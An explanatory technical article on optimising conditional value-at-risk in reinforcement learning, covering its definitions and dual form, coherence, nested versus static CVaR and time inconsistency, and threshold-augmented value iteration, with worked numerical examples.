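# Conditional value-at-risk optimization in reinforcement learning

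## What is conditional value-at-risk, and why would a learning agent maximise it?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a risk measure from finance. It is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases, so at α = 0.05 it averages the worst 5%. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act, researchers use CVaR as a training objective when avoiding a rare disaster matters more than slightly improving the average. The agent then tries to raise the mean of its worst results rather than its overall mean. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) lists tasks including autonomous driving, robot collision avoidance, the timing of liver transplants, HIV treatment and the liquidation of investments.

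### The decision process and the ordinary objective

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. At each step, the agent observes the state, picks an action, moves to a next state drawn from those probabilities, and receives a numerical reward. One run from start to end is called an episode, or trajectory. "Markov" means that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

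A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also use what happened earlier in the episode. The return R of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Because transitions are random, the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes, so each policy has a distribution of returns. The ordinary objective is to find the policy with the highest mean return, E[R]. A value function gives the expected return from each state onwards.

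This objective is convenient in practice because some Markov policy always maximises it, so the agent can ignore its history when choosing actions (Godbout and Durand, 2025, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*). But the expectation weights outcomes by their likelihood alone, so the policy that is best on average may be catastrophic in some episodes. Godbout and Durand give the example of a surgical planner that looks for the shortest path to an organ. That path may run too close to an artery or a nerve.

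The discussion from here on uses two example policies. Policy A has ten equally likely returns: −20, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 13. Policy B always returns 4. The means are 5 and 4, so an agent that maximises expected return picks A despite its one-in-ten chance of returning −20.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) at risk level α is the α-quantile of the return, the value at which the worst fraction α of returns ends. For policy A at α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of −20 and 2, and any value from 2 to 4 separates these two from the rest. Godbout and Durand's definition gives a VaR of 2 and Hau and colleagues' gives 4, but the CVaR is the same either way.

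CVaR is the average of all the quantiles up to α:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(R) dβ

Policy A's quantile is −20 over the first tenth of probability and 2 over the second, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 is (−20 + 2)/2 = −9. Policy B's CVaR is 4 at every level, so an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 picks B.

If the return has a continuous distribution, the integral simplifies to the expected return given that the return is at or below VaR. With discrete returns, the two can differ. At α = 0.15, the worst 15% of policy A's episodes include all those that return −20 but only half of those that return 2, so the CVaR is (0.10 × (−20) + 0.05 × 2)/0.15, or about −12.7. The conditional average of all returns at or below 2 would still be −9, because it covers the worst 20% of episodes.

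Lowering the risk level α from 1 towards 0 moves CVaR from the ordinary mean towards the worst possible return.

| Risk level α | CVaR of policy A | CVaR of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20 | 4 |
| 0.2 | −9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |

Policy B has the higher CVaR when α is below about 0.89, and the other policy has the higher CVaR above that level. Even mild risk aversion therefore puts a lot of weight on a single bad return in ten.

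Financial writers mostly work with losses and label the level by the share of cases outside the tail, so their "95%" is α = 0.05 here. They also call the same quantity, up to a change of sign, expected shortfall. This section uses static CVaR, which is applied once, from the start, to the return of the whole episode. Nested CVaR is a different objective that applies the measure again at every step.

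### Two formulas behind the algorithms

Computing CVaR straight from the definition takes two stages, first the quantile and then the average below it, and the quantile shifts each time the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that does both at once. They wrote it for losses. For returns it takes the form that Luo and Delage (2026) use in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*:

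CVaR_α(R) = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[(y − R)⁺] }

Here (x)⁺ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so (y − R)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of a trial threshold y. Raising y slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and increases the second term, which is subtracted, by that amount times the probability of a return below y, divided by α. The whole expression therefore rises while that probability is less than α and falls once it exceeds α, so its maximum is at y = VaR.

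For policy A with α = 0.2, the factor 1/α is 5. At y = 2, only the return of −20 is below the threshold, by 22, so the expected shortfall is 2.2 and the expression equals 2 − 5 × 2.2 = −9. At y = 4, the shortfalls are 24 and 2, so the expected shortfall is 2.6 and the expression equals 4 − 5 × 2.6 = −9. The expression is also −9 everywhere between these two thresholds, so the disagreement over which end of the gap to use does not affect the result. It is lower outside this range, equalling −10 at both y = 0 and y = 6.

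The formula is useful because fixing y leaves only an expectation to optimise, which reinforcement learning methods can already do. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that optimising over the decision and the threshold together gives the same optimum as optimising CVaR directly, with VaR as a by-product. In portfolio choice, the setting they studied, the joint problem is also convex, so it has no false local optima, and it reduces to a linear programme when a finite sample stands in for the distribution. This convexity does not generally carry over to reinforcement learning, because it requires a loss that is convex in the decision, and the negative return of a policy is not in general convex in, say, the weights of a neural network.

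The dual form describes the same number as the outcome of a game. An adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes so as to make the mean return as low as possible, subject to a cap: it may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must still sum to one. In symbols,

CVaR_α(R) = min over ξ of E[ξR], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

where ξ is the multiplier that the adversary attaches to each outcome. For policy A at α = 0.2 the cap is 5. The adversary raises the probability of −20 from 0.1 to 0.5 and does the same for the return of 2. That uses up all the probability there is, the other eight outcomes get none, and the mean under the distorted distribution is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 2 = −9. Against policy B the adversary can achieve nothing.

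Godbout and Durand call 1/α the perturbation budget. It is smallest at α = 1, where the adversary cannot change the probabilities, and grows without limit as α approaches zero. The game also shows that maximising CVaR protects against errors in the model. A policy with a CVaR of 4 at α = 0.2 still earns at least 4 on average if the true frequencies of its episodes differ from the assumed ones by a factor of up to five. This protection does not extend to outcomes that the model gives zero probability, because the adversary can only multiply probabilities. A disaster that the simulator never generates therefore has no effect on the CVaR that the agent maximises.

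### Coherence, and the road from finance

Banks settled on VaR first. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, report that essentially all banks and regulators used it at the time, and they observe that it measures something odd, the least that one loses in the worst cases. VaR does not depend on how much worse the rest of those cases are. If policy A's −20 became −200, its VaR at α = 0.2 would not change, while its CVaR would fall from −9 to −99.

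The formal complaint against VaR came from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), who in *Coherent Measures of Risk* set out four properties that a measure of risk should have and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of returns, and with CVaR as the score, they amount to the following:

- A return that is at least as high in every case gets at least as high a score.
- Adding a fixed amount to every return adds that amount to the score.
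- Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by it.
- The score of a sum of two returns is at least the sum of their scores. Finance states this for risk instead of score, as subadditivity: pooling two positions never creates risk.

The VaR of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2018), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, a working paper first circulated in 2001, give an example with two bonds that never default together. Each pays 70 with probability 3%, 90 with probability 2% and 100 otherwise, for an average of 98.9. At the 5% level, the VaR of each bond, measured as a loss from that average, is 8.9, because the probability of a payment of 70 is below 5%. A portfolio of both bonds contains one payment of 70 with probability 6%, so its VaR is 27.8, more than the 17.8 sum of the two bonds'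 VaRs. Someone who minimised VaR would conclude that diversifying adds risk. The expected shortfall is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the portfolio, which is less than the sum of 41.8.

Acerbi and Tasche prove in a few lines that CVaR passes this test, and a sample shows why. In a sample of n equally likely cases with two returns each, the average of the w lowest totals is smallest when the same w cases also have the w lowest values of each return. The average then equals the sum of the two separate tail averages, so it can never fall below that sum. This argument needs exactly w cases in the tail. The conditional average "at or below VaR" can include more than w cases when several outcomes tie or the distribution has jumps, and the companion paper *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* shows that this simpler quantity can fail to be coherent.

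Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote in 1999 that CVaR had not become a standard in the finance industry, though insurers were adopting it. VaR computed from scenarios can have many local optima, a practical obstacle that their method avoided. Their sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), extended the linear-programming technique to discrete distributions, the kind that simulated scenarios produce. In 2023, Hau and colleagues described coherent measures such as CVaR as gold standards in banking regulation, citing the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 2019 text.

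The argument from pooled portfolios matters rather little to a learning agent. A bank adds up the risks of its branches, and a regulator wants the sum to cover the risk of the whole bank, but an agent has one return per episode and usually nothing to add it to. CVaR's sensitivity to the depth of the tail does matter a great deal. An agent that maximised VaR at α = 0.05 would have no reason to avoid a crash that happens in 4% of episodes, and would accept that risk for a small gain in speed. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori describe a similar case in finance, in which a seller of protection nearly always earns small sums and very rarely loses a fortune, yet has a VaR that shows no risk at all.

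Luo and Delage list other risk measures for reinforcement learning, including variance, Gini deviation (another measure of spread) and several relatives of VaR. Variance, the most familiar, penalises unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. If policy A's best return rose from 13 to 1,300, its variance would increase sharply. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that when returns are normally distributed, minimising variance, VaR or CVaR leads to the same portfolio, provided that the required mean return is a binding constraint and the tail covers no more than half of the distribution. The case for CVaR is strongest when returns are lopsided, as they are for a robot that usually arrives on time but occasionally hits a wall.

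### What CVaR leaves out, and the mixture with the mean

The rise from 13 to 1,300 would also leave policy A's CVaR at α = 0.2 at −9, because CVaR ignores every difference above the quantile. Two policies with the same worst fifth of returns have the same CVaR, even if one does much better in the other four fifths. An agent that learns from experience therefore gets little or no information from good episodes about what to do.

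CVaR depends only on the average of the returns in the tail. If policy A's two worst returns were −9 and −9 instead of −20 and 2, its CVaR at α = 0.2 would be the same, although most people who fear disasters would welcome the change.

The usual reply to the first problem is to put the mean back in. The agent maximises a mixture,

(1 − w) E[R] + w CVaR_α(R)

with a weight w between 0 and 1. The idea comes from portfolio choice, where Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper mentions earlier work on utility functions that balance CVaR against return, and it is by now a stock item in optimisation software: mpi-sppy's *Risk Management (CVaR)*, the manual page of a package for decisions under uncertainty, offers the same weighted sum for costs. The mixture keeps the good behaviour under addition, since Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori proved that adding a linear term such as the mean preserves subadditivity.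 In the language of the dual form, the adversary must now leave every outcome a multiplier of at least 1 − w. With w = 0.5 and α = 0.2, policy A's two worst returns get a multiplier of 3 and the other eight get 0.5, for a score of −2, and an improvement anywhere in the distribution raises the score.

This adds a second number to choose, the weight w, which can determine which policy wins. Policy A scores 5 − 14w and policy B scores 4, so A wins only if w is below 1/14, about 0.07. Neither the axioms nor the formulas determine w. Some find a constraint easier to justify than a weight. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) choose portfolios that minimise the CVaR of losses subject to a required mean return. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, instead maximise the mean subject to a limit on CVaR. If the designer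 in the example requires a CVaR of at least −10 at α = 0.2, policy A is admissible and wins because its mean is higher. If the minimum is −5, only B is admissible.

The mixture does not solve the second problem. Policy A, with −20 and 2 in its tail, and the variant with −9 and −9 have the same mean and the same CVaR at α = 0.2, so they tie for every w. Telling them apart requires another risk level, such as α = 0.1, where their CVaRs are −20 and −9. Krokhmal and colleagues therefore suggest constraining CVaR at several levels, which makes it possible to shape the distribution piece by piece.

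## Why does the ordinary Bellman equation not maximise CVaR?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms never compare whole policies. They work backwards from the end of the episode, exactly or approximately, and choose the action in each state by looking only at the value of the states that can follow. For the expected return, the Bellman equation describes this step:

V(s) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′)]

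Here V(s) is the highest expected return from state s onwards, r is the reward for taking action a, and s′ is the next state. The equation relies on the tower property of expectation. If you compute the mean return given each possible outcome of the first step, then average those means weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, you get the overall mean return.

E[R] = E[ E[R | first step] ]

The mean has the tower property, which says that the overall mean is the probability-weighted average of the means after each possible first step. The agent can therefore raise the overall mean by raising the mean after each first step separately. It can also ignore the rewards it has already received, because they add the same amount to every option. Adding a constant to every return shifts CVaR by that constant too, so the ordinary Bellman equation fails for CVaR because CVaR lacks the tower property.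 Hau and colleagues note that most static risk measures lack it.

### A coin and a gamble

In a two-step episode without discounting, a fair coin flip first gives a reward of 0 or 4. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 3 and a gamble that gives 0 or 8 with equal probability. The coin affects only the first reward, so the agent is in the same state at the second step either way. If the agent's choice can depend on the first reward, there are four deterministic policies. At α = 0.5, the tail is the worse half of each policy's returns.

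| Policy | Returns, each with probability 1/4 | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 3, 3, 7, 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Always gamble | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 0, 7, 7, 8 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Gamble only after 4 | 3, 3, 4, 12 | 5.5 | 3 |

The gamble has a mean of 4, so an agent that maximises the expected return always gambles. That policy has the lowest CVaR, and the policy with the highest CVaR gambles only when the coin has paid 0.

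A Markov policy cannot do this, because the current state does not reveal the coin's result. Randomising does not help either. If the agent gambles with probability q, the worse half of outcomes consists of returns of 0, 3 and 4, with probabilities q/4, (1 − q)/2 and q/4, so the CVaR is 3 − q. No Markov policy achieves a CVaR above 3, and the best policy is history-dependent. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that most policy gradient methods for CVaR nevertheless search only among Markov policies.

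The choice looks odd, but it follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula. For a fixed threshold y, the best policy minimises the average shortfall below y, and the best threshold here is 7. After a reward of 0, the agent is 7 short. The safe payment would leave it 4 short, while the gamble would leave it either 7 short or not short at all, an average of 3.5, so it gambles. After a reward of 4, it is only 3 short and the safe payment closes the gap exactly, so it takes the payment. The reward so far is the only part of the history that matters, so the standard solution adds it to the state.

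### Nested CVaR

An obvious repair is to put CVaR where the expectation stood:

N(s) = max over a of CVaR_α[r + γN(s′)]

This defines a different objective, nested CVaR, which many authors call dynamic CVaR. In the example, the safe payment at the second step has a CVaR of 3 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the agent takes the safe payment. The coin then leads to a value of 3 or 7, and the worse half is 3, so "always safe" has a nested CVaR of 3. The policy that gambles only after a 0 has values of 0 and 7 after the two coin results, so its nested CVaR is 0. The recursion therefore selects "always safe".

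The nested equation is as convenient as the original. Lim and Malik report in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that repeatedly applying the recursion converges to a single solution, and that a deterministic Markov policy attains it. Both results go back to work by Andrzej Ruszczyński in 2010.

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) restates the known result that, among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the expectation and the worst case equal a composition of one-step measures. These are the two ends of the CVaR scale, α = 1 and α → 0, so no one-step measure in that class, applied repeatedly, reproduces static CVaR at a level between them. According to a theorem in *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022), dropping the requirement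 that risk scale with the size of the stakes widens the choice only to the entropic risk measures, a one-parameter family that weights returns exponentially.

### Abandoning the plan

Suppose the agent plans to gamble only after a 0, and the coin pays 0. If it then recomputes CVaR at α = 0.5 for the rest of the episode, it gets 3 for the safe payment and 0 for the gamble, so it takes the safe payment. It would also take the safe payment after a 4. An agent that recomputes in this way therefore always takes the safe payment, and its CVaR from the start is 3 instead of the 3.5 it had planned for.

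Economists and control theorists call this time inconsistency. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines an objective as time-consistent if a policy that is optimal at the start is still optimal at every later stage. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) uses a related condition on rankings, which requires that an option that scores at least as well as another in every situation that can arise tomorrow also scores at least as well today. Static CVaR violates this condition. If the coin pays 0, "always safe" scores higher than gambling only after a 0 (3 against 0), and if it pays 4, the two score the same (7 each, counting the coin). Yet "always safe" scores lower at the start.

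The reversal happens because the outcomes in the tail change from stage to stage, as *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) observes. Before the coin is tossed, a plan to gamble after a 0 changes the worse half of the returns from two 3s to a 0 and a 7. The 7 comes from the other branch, and it is in the worse half because the gamble's other outcome, 8, is higher. Once the coin has paid 0, the other branch is no longer possible, and the same gamble replaces a 3 in the worse half with a 0.

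The inconsistency depends on both the measure used at the start and the one the agent applies later. Shapiro and Li show that for any policy that no rival beats uniformly, one can construct later measures under which that policy stays optimal. In the coin example, the expected shortfall below 7 is such a measure, because an agent that keeps its original threshold has no reason to change its policy.

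A policy that is optimal under nested CVaR can still be inconsistent. The policy "gamble only after 4" has a nested CVaR of 3, which ties with "always safe", even though gambling after a 4 lowers the value there from 7 to 4. The tie is possible because CVaR can stay the same when outcomes above the tail get worse. Solving the recursion backwards avoids the problem because it selects the best action in every state, including states that do not affect the initial score.

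### Risk-neutral in the tail, indifferent above it

Minimising the expected shortfall below y is the same as maximising the mean of min(R, y), the return capped at y. If every possible return is below y, the cap never applies, so the agent maximises the mean return and is risk-neutral. The agent is indifferent between actions if every possible return is above y, because the capped return is then always y. It is risk-averse only while the episode could still end above or below y.

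Both extremes occur if the coin's higher payment is 10 instead of 4. Every episode in which the coin pays 0 then returns at most 8, and every other episode returns at least 10, so the worse half is exactly the episodes that start with a 0. After a 0, the agent gambles because gambling pays 4 on average and the alternative pays 3, which makes the CVaR 4. After a 10, either choice gives the same CVaR.

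Lim and Malik describe a static agent that takes more risk once it has collected plenty of reward, whereas the agent in the coin example takes more risk after a bad start. Both patterns follow from the threshold. An agent far above it can take risks freely because CVaR ignores losses that leave the return above the threshold. Far below it, only the average return matters, so the agent has no reason to avoid risk.

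This indifference matters in practice because a tie-breaking rule must then decide what the agent does, and at a small α this can happen in most episodes. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) prove in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* that an agent following a CVaR-optimal policy can switch to any other policy that is certain to keep the return at or above VaR, without changing the CVaR. They compared two rules on a ten-stage stock-purchasing task at α = 0.02. Once the danger had passed, one rule kept guarding against the worst case and the other maximised the mean. Over 20,000 episodes, the second rule raised the average profit from about 114 to about 150, while the average over the worst 2% of episodes stayed between 13 and 14. An agent that maximised only the expected profit earned about 164 on average, but lost an average of about 16 in its worst 2% of episodes.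 Maximising CVaR first and then the mean gives up none of the CVaR and, unlike the mixture of the two, needs no weight.

### The case for each objective

A list of returns is enough to check a static CVaR, but not to determine a nested one. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) choose static CVaR in *Return Capping* because its plain meaning makes it easier to set a level of risk aversion. According to Muni and colleagues, the nested objective need not measure the lower tail of the overall return. Iancu and colleagues report that managers they spoke to suspected that compounding risk over time would give "overly conservative" assessments.

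Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example in which the managers are right. An agent can quit for a certain −4 or proceed. Proceeding returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second decision, between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the outcomes of the second decision make up the whole tail, so the static agent evaluates that decision at an effective risk level of 1 and gambles, which gives a CVaR of 0.7. Gagne and Dayan then add a chain of events after the second decision that ends in −5 and has a probability, from the start, of one in 10,000. This barely affects the static CVaR, but an agent that maximises nested CVaR quits at once for the −4.

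The reason can be seen in the dual form, where an adversary can multiply probabilities by at most 1/α. In static CVaR this limit applies to the probability of the whole episode, but in nested CVaR it applies to each transition, so over T steps the adversary can multiply an episode's probability by up to (1/α)ᵀ. With α = 0.1 and four steps, an episode with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can become certain.

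However, the cap on each step also limits the adversary, so nested CVaR is sometimes the less cautious of the two. Lim and Malik give one example where it is more cautious and one where it is less. To compare them numerically, let α = 0.5 and suppose the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.1 and a task with a reward of 1.

- In the first task, the agent has two attempts and needs one success, and each attempt fails with probability 0.6. Both fail in 36% of episodes, so the static CVaR is (0.36 × 0 + 0.14 × 1)/0.5 = 0.28, and the task beats the sure 0.1. The nested CVaR is 0, because more than half of the outcomes are failures at each step.
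- In the second task, the agent must succeed twice, each time with probability 0.7. It fails in 51% of episodes, so the static CVaR is 0 and the sure payment is better. The nested adversary can only lower each success probability from 0.7 to 0.4, which leaves 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the nested agent takes on the task.

Repeating CVaR at every step is too cautious in many problems, but not in all. Iancu and colleagues prove that it may overstate or understate risk relative to applying CVaR once. They also show that a nested score must use the worst case at its last stage if it is never to understate that risk.

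However, nested CVaR gives preferences that do not reverse as the episode unfolds, and it needs no extra state variable. Iancu and colleagues report that critics regard time inconsistency as a sign of irrational behaviour. How much this matters depends on whether the plan can be revised later. Time inconsistency does no harm to a robot that runs a fixed policy, but fund managers who review every position each month may well abandon a plan that was optimal in January. Learning algorithms can have the same problem when they recompute CVaR at every step, as several distributional methods do.

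A gridworld from Gagne and Dayan shows the consequences of keeping to the original plan. The agent starts in the top row and can head right for a goal with a reward of 3 or left to quit with a reward of −2. Any move may make it slip down a row, towards a lava pit with a reward of −15, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. At α = 0.18, the nested agent quits at the start. An agent that recomputes CVaR in every state sets off for the goal but turns back after a slip. The static agent heads for the goal from every square, even in the row just above the lava, although it would quit if it had started there. Turning back would lower the CVaR measured from the original start, because those squares already belong to the tail. A designer who finds that behaviour beside the lava unacceptable has a reason to prefer nested CVaR apart from computational convenience.

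## How does value iteration work when the state records the reward so far?

In the coin example, the best policy gambles only after the coin pays 0, so at the second step the agent must know how much it has already collected. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) built a general method on this idea in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (average value-at-risk is another name for CVaR). They add one number to the state, which turns maximising static CVaR into a family of ordinary expected-value problems. Value iteration can solve these by repeatedly applying a Bellman equation. They work with costs, which this section converts to returns by changing the sign.

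### Fixing the threshold

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula expresses CVaR as a maximum over a threshold y. The best CVaR over all policies is therefore a double maximum, and the two maximisations can change places:

max over π of CVaR_α(R) = max over y of { y + (1/α) max over π of E[−(y − R)⁺] }

In the inner problem, y is fixed, and the agent maximises the expectation of a single reward, −(y − R)⁺, received at the end of the episode. Mead and colleagues' return capping addresses the same problem with a policy gradient. Because the objective is an expectation, a Bellman equation is possible again, but the final reward depends on the whole return, and the current state does not record the reward collected so far.

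The extra number supplies it. Let b be the remaining threshold, the return that the agent must still collect, counted from the present step, to reach y. It starts at b = y, and after a reward r it becomes

b′ = (b − r)/γ

Dividing by γ converts the gap into the units of the next step. With y = 10, γ = 0.5 and a first reward of 4, the agent is 6 short, but rewards at the next step count only half as much, so it needs a return of 12 from that step on. Without discounting, b falls by r.

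The Bellman equation on the enlarged state is

V(s, b) = max over a of γ E[V(s′, (b − r)/γ)]

with V(s, b) = −b⁺ once the episode is over. V(s, b) is minus the smallest expected shortfall that the agent can achieve from state s with b still to collect. Backward induction computes it for every pair (s, b) at the last step, then at the step before, and so on to the start. The final stage is a search over y for the highest value of y + V(s₀, y)/α, where s₀ is the initial state. To act, the agent sets b to the winning y and updates it after every reward.

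### Why one number is enough history

Suppose the agent has collected discounted rewards of G in its first t steps. The return is then R = G + γᵗR′, where R′ is the return of the rest of the episode counted from now, and the final shortfall is

(y − R)⁺ = γᵗ(b − R′)⁺, with b = (y − G)/γᵗ

The factor γᵗ is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice. Two histories that end in the same state at the same step with the same b leave the agent with the same problem, regardless of which rewards it received or in what order.

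Bäuerle and Ott prove that for a fixed threshold no history-dependent policy does better than the best policy that depends only on s, b and, if the horizon is finite, the step number. They also prove that a best threshold exists. The function to maximise over y is continuous, and for α below 1 it falls without limit as y becomes very low or very high, because a very low y gives a score of just y and a very high y incurs a shortfall that is multiplied by 1/α. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove the corresponding result for undiscounted episodes of fixed length. They call b the budget and use the enlarged state to bound how much an agent loses while it learns.

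The number the state records depends on the objective. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, study systems in which the largest cost of an episode matters more than the sum, such as the highest water level in a stormwater tank. They use the same two stages, an inner problem with a fixed threshold and an outer search, but their state records the largest cost so far.

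### The coin and the gamble, solved backwards

Backward induction starts with the choice at the second step, between a safe payment of 3 and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 8. If the remaining threshold b is between 0 and 8, the safe payment leaves a shortfall of (b − 3)⁺ and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of b/2. The agent therefore takes the safe payment when b is below 6 and gambles when b is above 6. Gambling is still better when b is above 8, with an average shortfall of b − 4 compared with b − 3 for the safe payment. If b is zero or negative, neither choice can cause a shortfall, so the agent is indifferent.

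The first step involves no choice, only a coin flip that either leaves b at y or lowers it to y − 4. In the table, the numbers after each choice are expected shortfalls, and the score is y − (overall expected shortfall)/α.

| Threshold y | After a 0 | After a 4 | Expected shortfall | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safe, 0 | either, 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | safe, 2 | safe, 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
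| 7 | gamble, 3.5 | safe, 0 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 5.25 |
| 8 | gamble, 4 | safe, 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 12 | gamble, 8 | gamble, 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

At α = 0.5, the best threshold is 7, with a score of 3.5, and its policy gambles only after a 0. This agrees with the direct comparison of all four policies. A threshold of 8 gives the same policy but a score of only 3. The wrong threshold understates a policy's CVaR, because the CVaR is the maximum score over all thresholds.

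The risk level α affects only the last two columns. The choices and shortfalls are the same for every α, so one backward pass over all values of b is enough. At α = 1, these shortfalls give a best score of 6, the mean return of always gambling.

### The search over thresholds

The outer search can have false optima even though it has only one variable. In the example at α = 0.5, the score stays at 3 from y = 3 to y = 6, rises to 3.5 at y = 7 and then falls. A search that starts at y = 4 and moves only uphill stops there, because the score is flat around that point. For any single policy the score is concave in y, so it has no false optima. But the best policy changes with y, and the maximum of several concave functions need not be concave. Here the flat stretch comes from "always safe" and the peak comes from "gamble only after 0".

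Bäuerle and Ott call the computation "quite hard" in practice, both for this reason and because each threshold they try requires solving another decision process. In their setting, the score changes by at most (1 + α)/α for each unit of change in the threshold y, so searching a fine enough grid of thresholds gives a score close to the best one. At α = 0.05 this limit is 21, and a grid spacing of about 0.01 is enough to get within roughly 0.1 of the best score.

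Bäuerle and Ott's numerical example is a casino game that favours the player. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds. In each round she bets any whole number of units up to her current capital, and she wins that amount with probability 0.8 or loses it otherwise. Betting everything every round gives the highest mean final capital, leaving her with 160 units in about 33% of games and nothing in the rest. They computed a CVaR-optimal policy for each of twelve risk levels and simulated each policy 100,000 times. The table gives the average final capital in the worst fraction α of games for four of these policies.

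| Policy optimised for | α ≈ 0.88 | α ≈ 0.51 | α ≈ 0.25 | α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α ≈ 0.88 (bets everything) | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| α ≈ 0.51 | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| α ≈ 0.25 | 9.23 | 8.68 | 7.36 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.025 (never bets) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Each policy has the highest score at its own risk level but can do badly at others. For example, the policy for α ≈ 0.51 averages 0.67 units in its worst quarter of games, much less than the 5 units the gambler would have kept by not playing. A designer who is unsure about α should check a policy at several levels.

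The game also shows when the extra state variable is unnecessary. The gambler's capital is already part of the state and reflects all her wins and losses, so once y is fixed, her capital determines b.

Bäuerle and Ott suggest another way to avoid the search: choosing the target y instead of α. The agent then minimises its average shortfall below y. This suits a designer who knows the return below which real harm begins but has no view on what fraction of episodes to count as the worst. Fixing y also avoids the time inconsistency that comes with fixing α.

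### A continuous variable and a late reward

The remaining threshold can take many values. If every reward is 0 or 1 and there is no discounting, an agent can have only 21 different totals after 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, the order of the rewards also matters, and each of the 2²⁰ possible sequences (more than a million) gives a different total. An exact table soon becomes impossible, so practical versions must round b or approximate V with a function. Chapman and colleagues also say the enlarged state limits what their method can handle. Another approach records the current risk level instead, but that variable is continuous too.

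Another difficulty is that the enlarged process gives zero reward at every step until the end, even if the original task gives informative rewards throughout. Backward induction on a known model with a fixed number of steps handles this well because it starts at the end, but an agent that learns from sampled episodes has to work out which of its many actions caused the final shortfall. This is Muni and colleagues' main practical objection to the classical formulation. They add that in a task without an end, the reward never arrives.

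### Why the classical operator can collapse to zero

With an infinite horizon there is no last step to start from, so value iteration begins with some initial function and repeatedly applies the Bellman operator, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. In ordinary problems the choice of initial function doesn't affect the limit, because the rewards in the equation determine it. But the equation for V(s, b) has no reward term, so all the information about shortfalls has to come from the initial function.

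Bäuerle and Ott start from −b⁺. After n sweeps, the result is the exact value of an n-step episode, and ignoring everything after n steps changes the value by at most γⁿ times the largest possible return. If rewards lie between −10 and 0 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible loss is 100 and 66 sweeps bring the error below 0.1. They prove that the true V is the only fixed point, the only function that the operator leaves unchanged, within a restricted class. For non-positive rewards, the functions in this class have these properties:

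- They never increase as b increases, and they fall by at most one unit for each unit of b.
- They are zero once b is low enough.
- Once b is positive, they equal −b plus a number that depends only on the state.

The functions in this class are unbounded because they fall forever as b grows. A table with finitely many entries is bounded, and so is a neural network whose output has fixed limits. Muni and colleagues prove that, among bounded functions, the same operator's only fixed point is the function that is zero everywhere. Zero is a fixed point because the equation adds no reward to it. The operator also shrinks the largest difference between any two bounded functions to at most γ times its size, so the distance from zero to any other bounded fixed point would be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if that distance is zero. The argument doesn't apply to the true V because its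 distance from zero is infinite.

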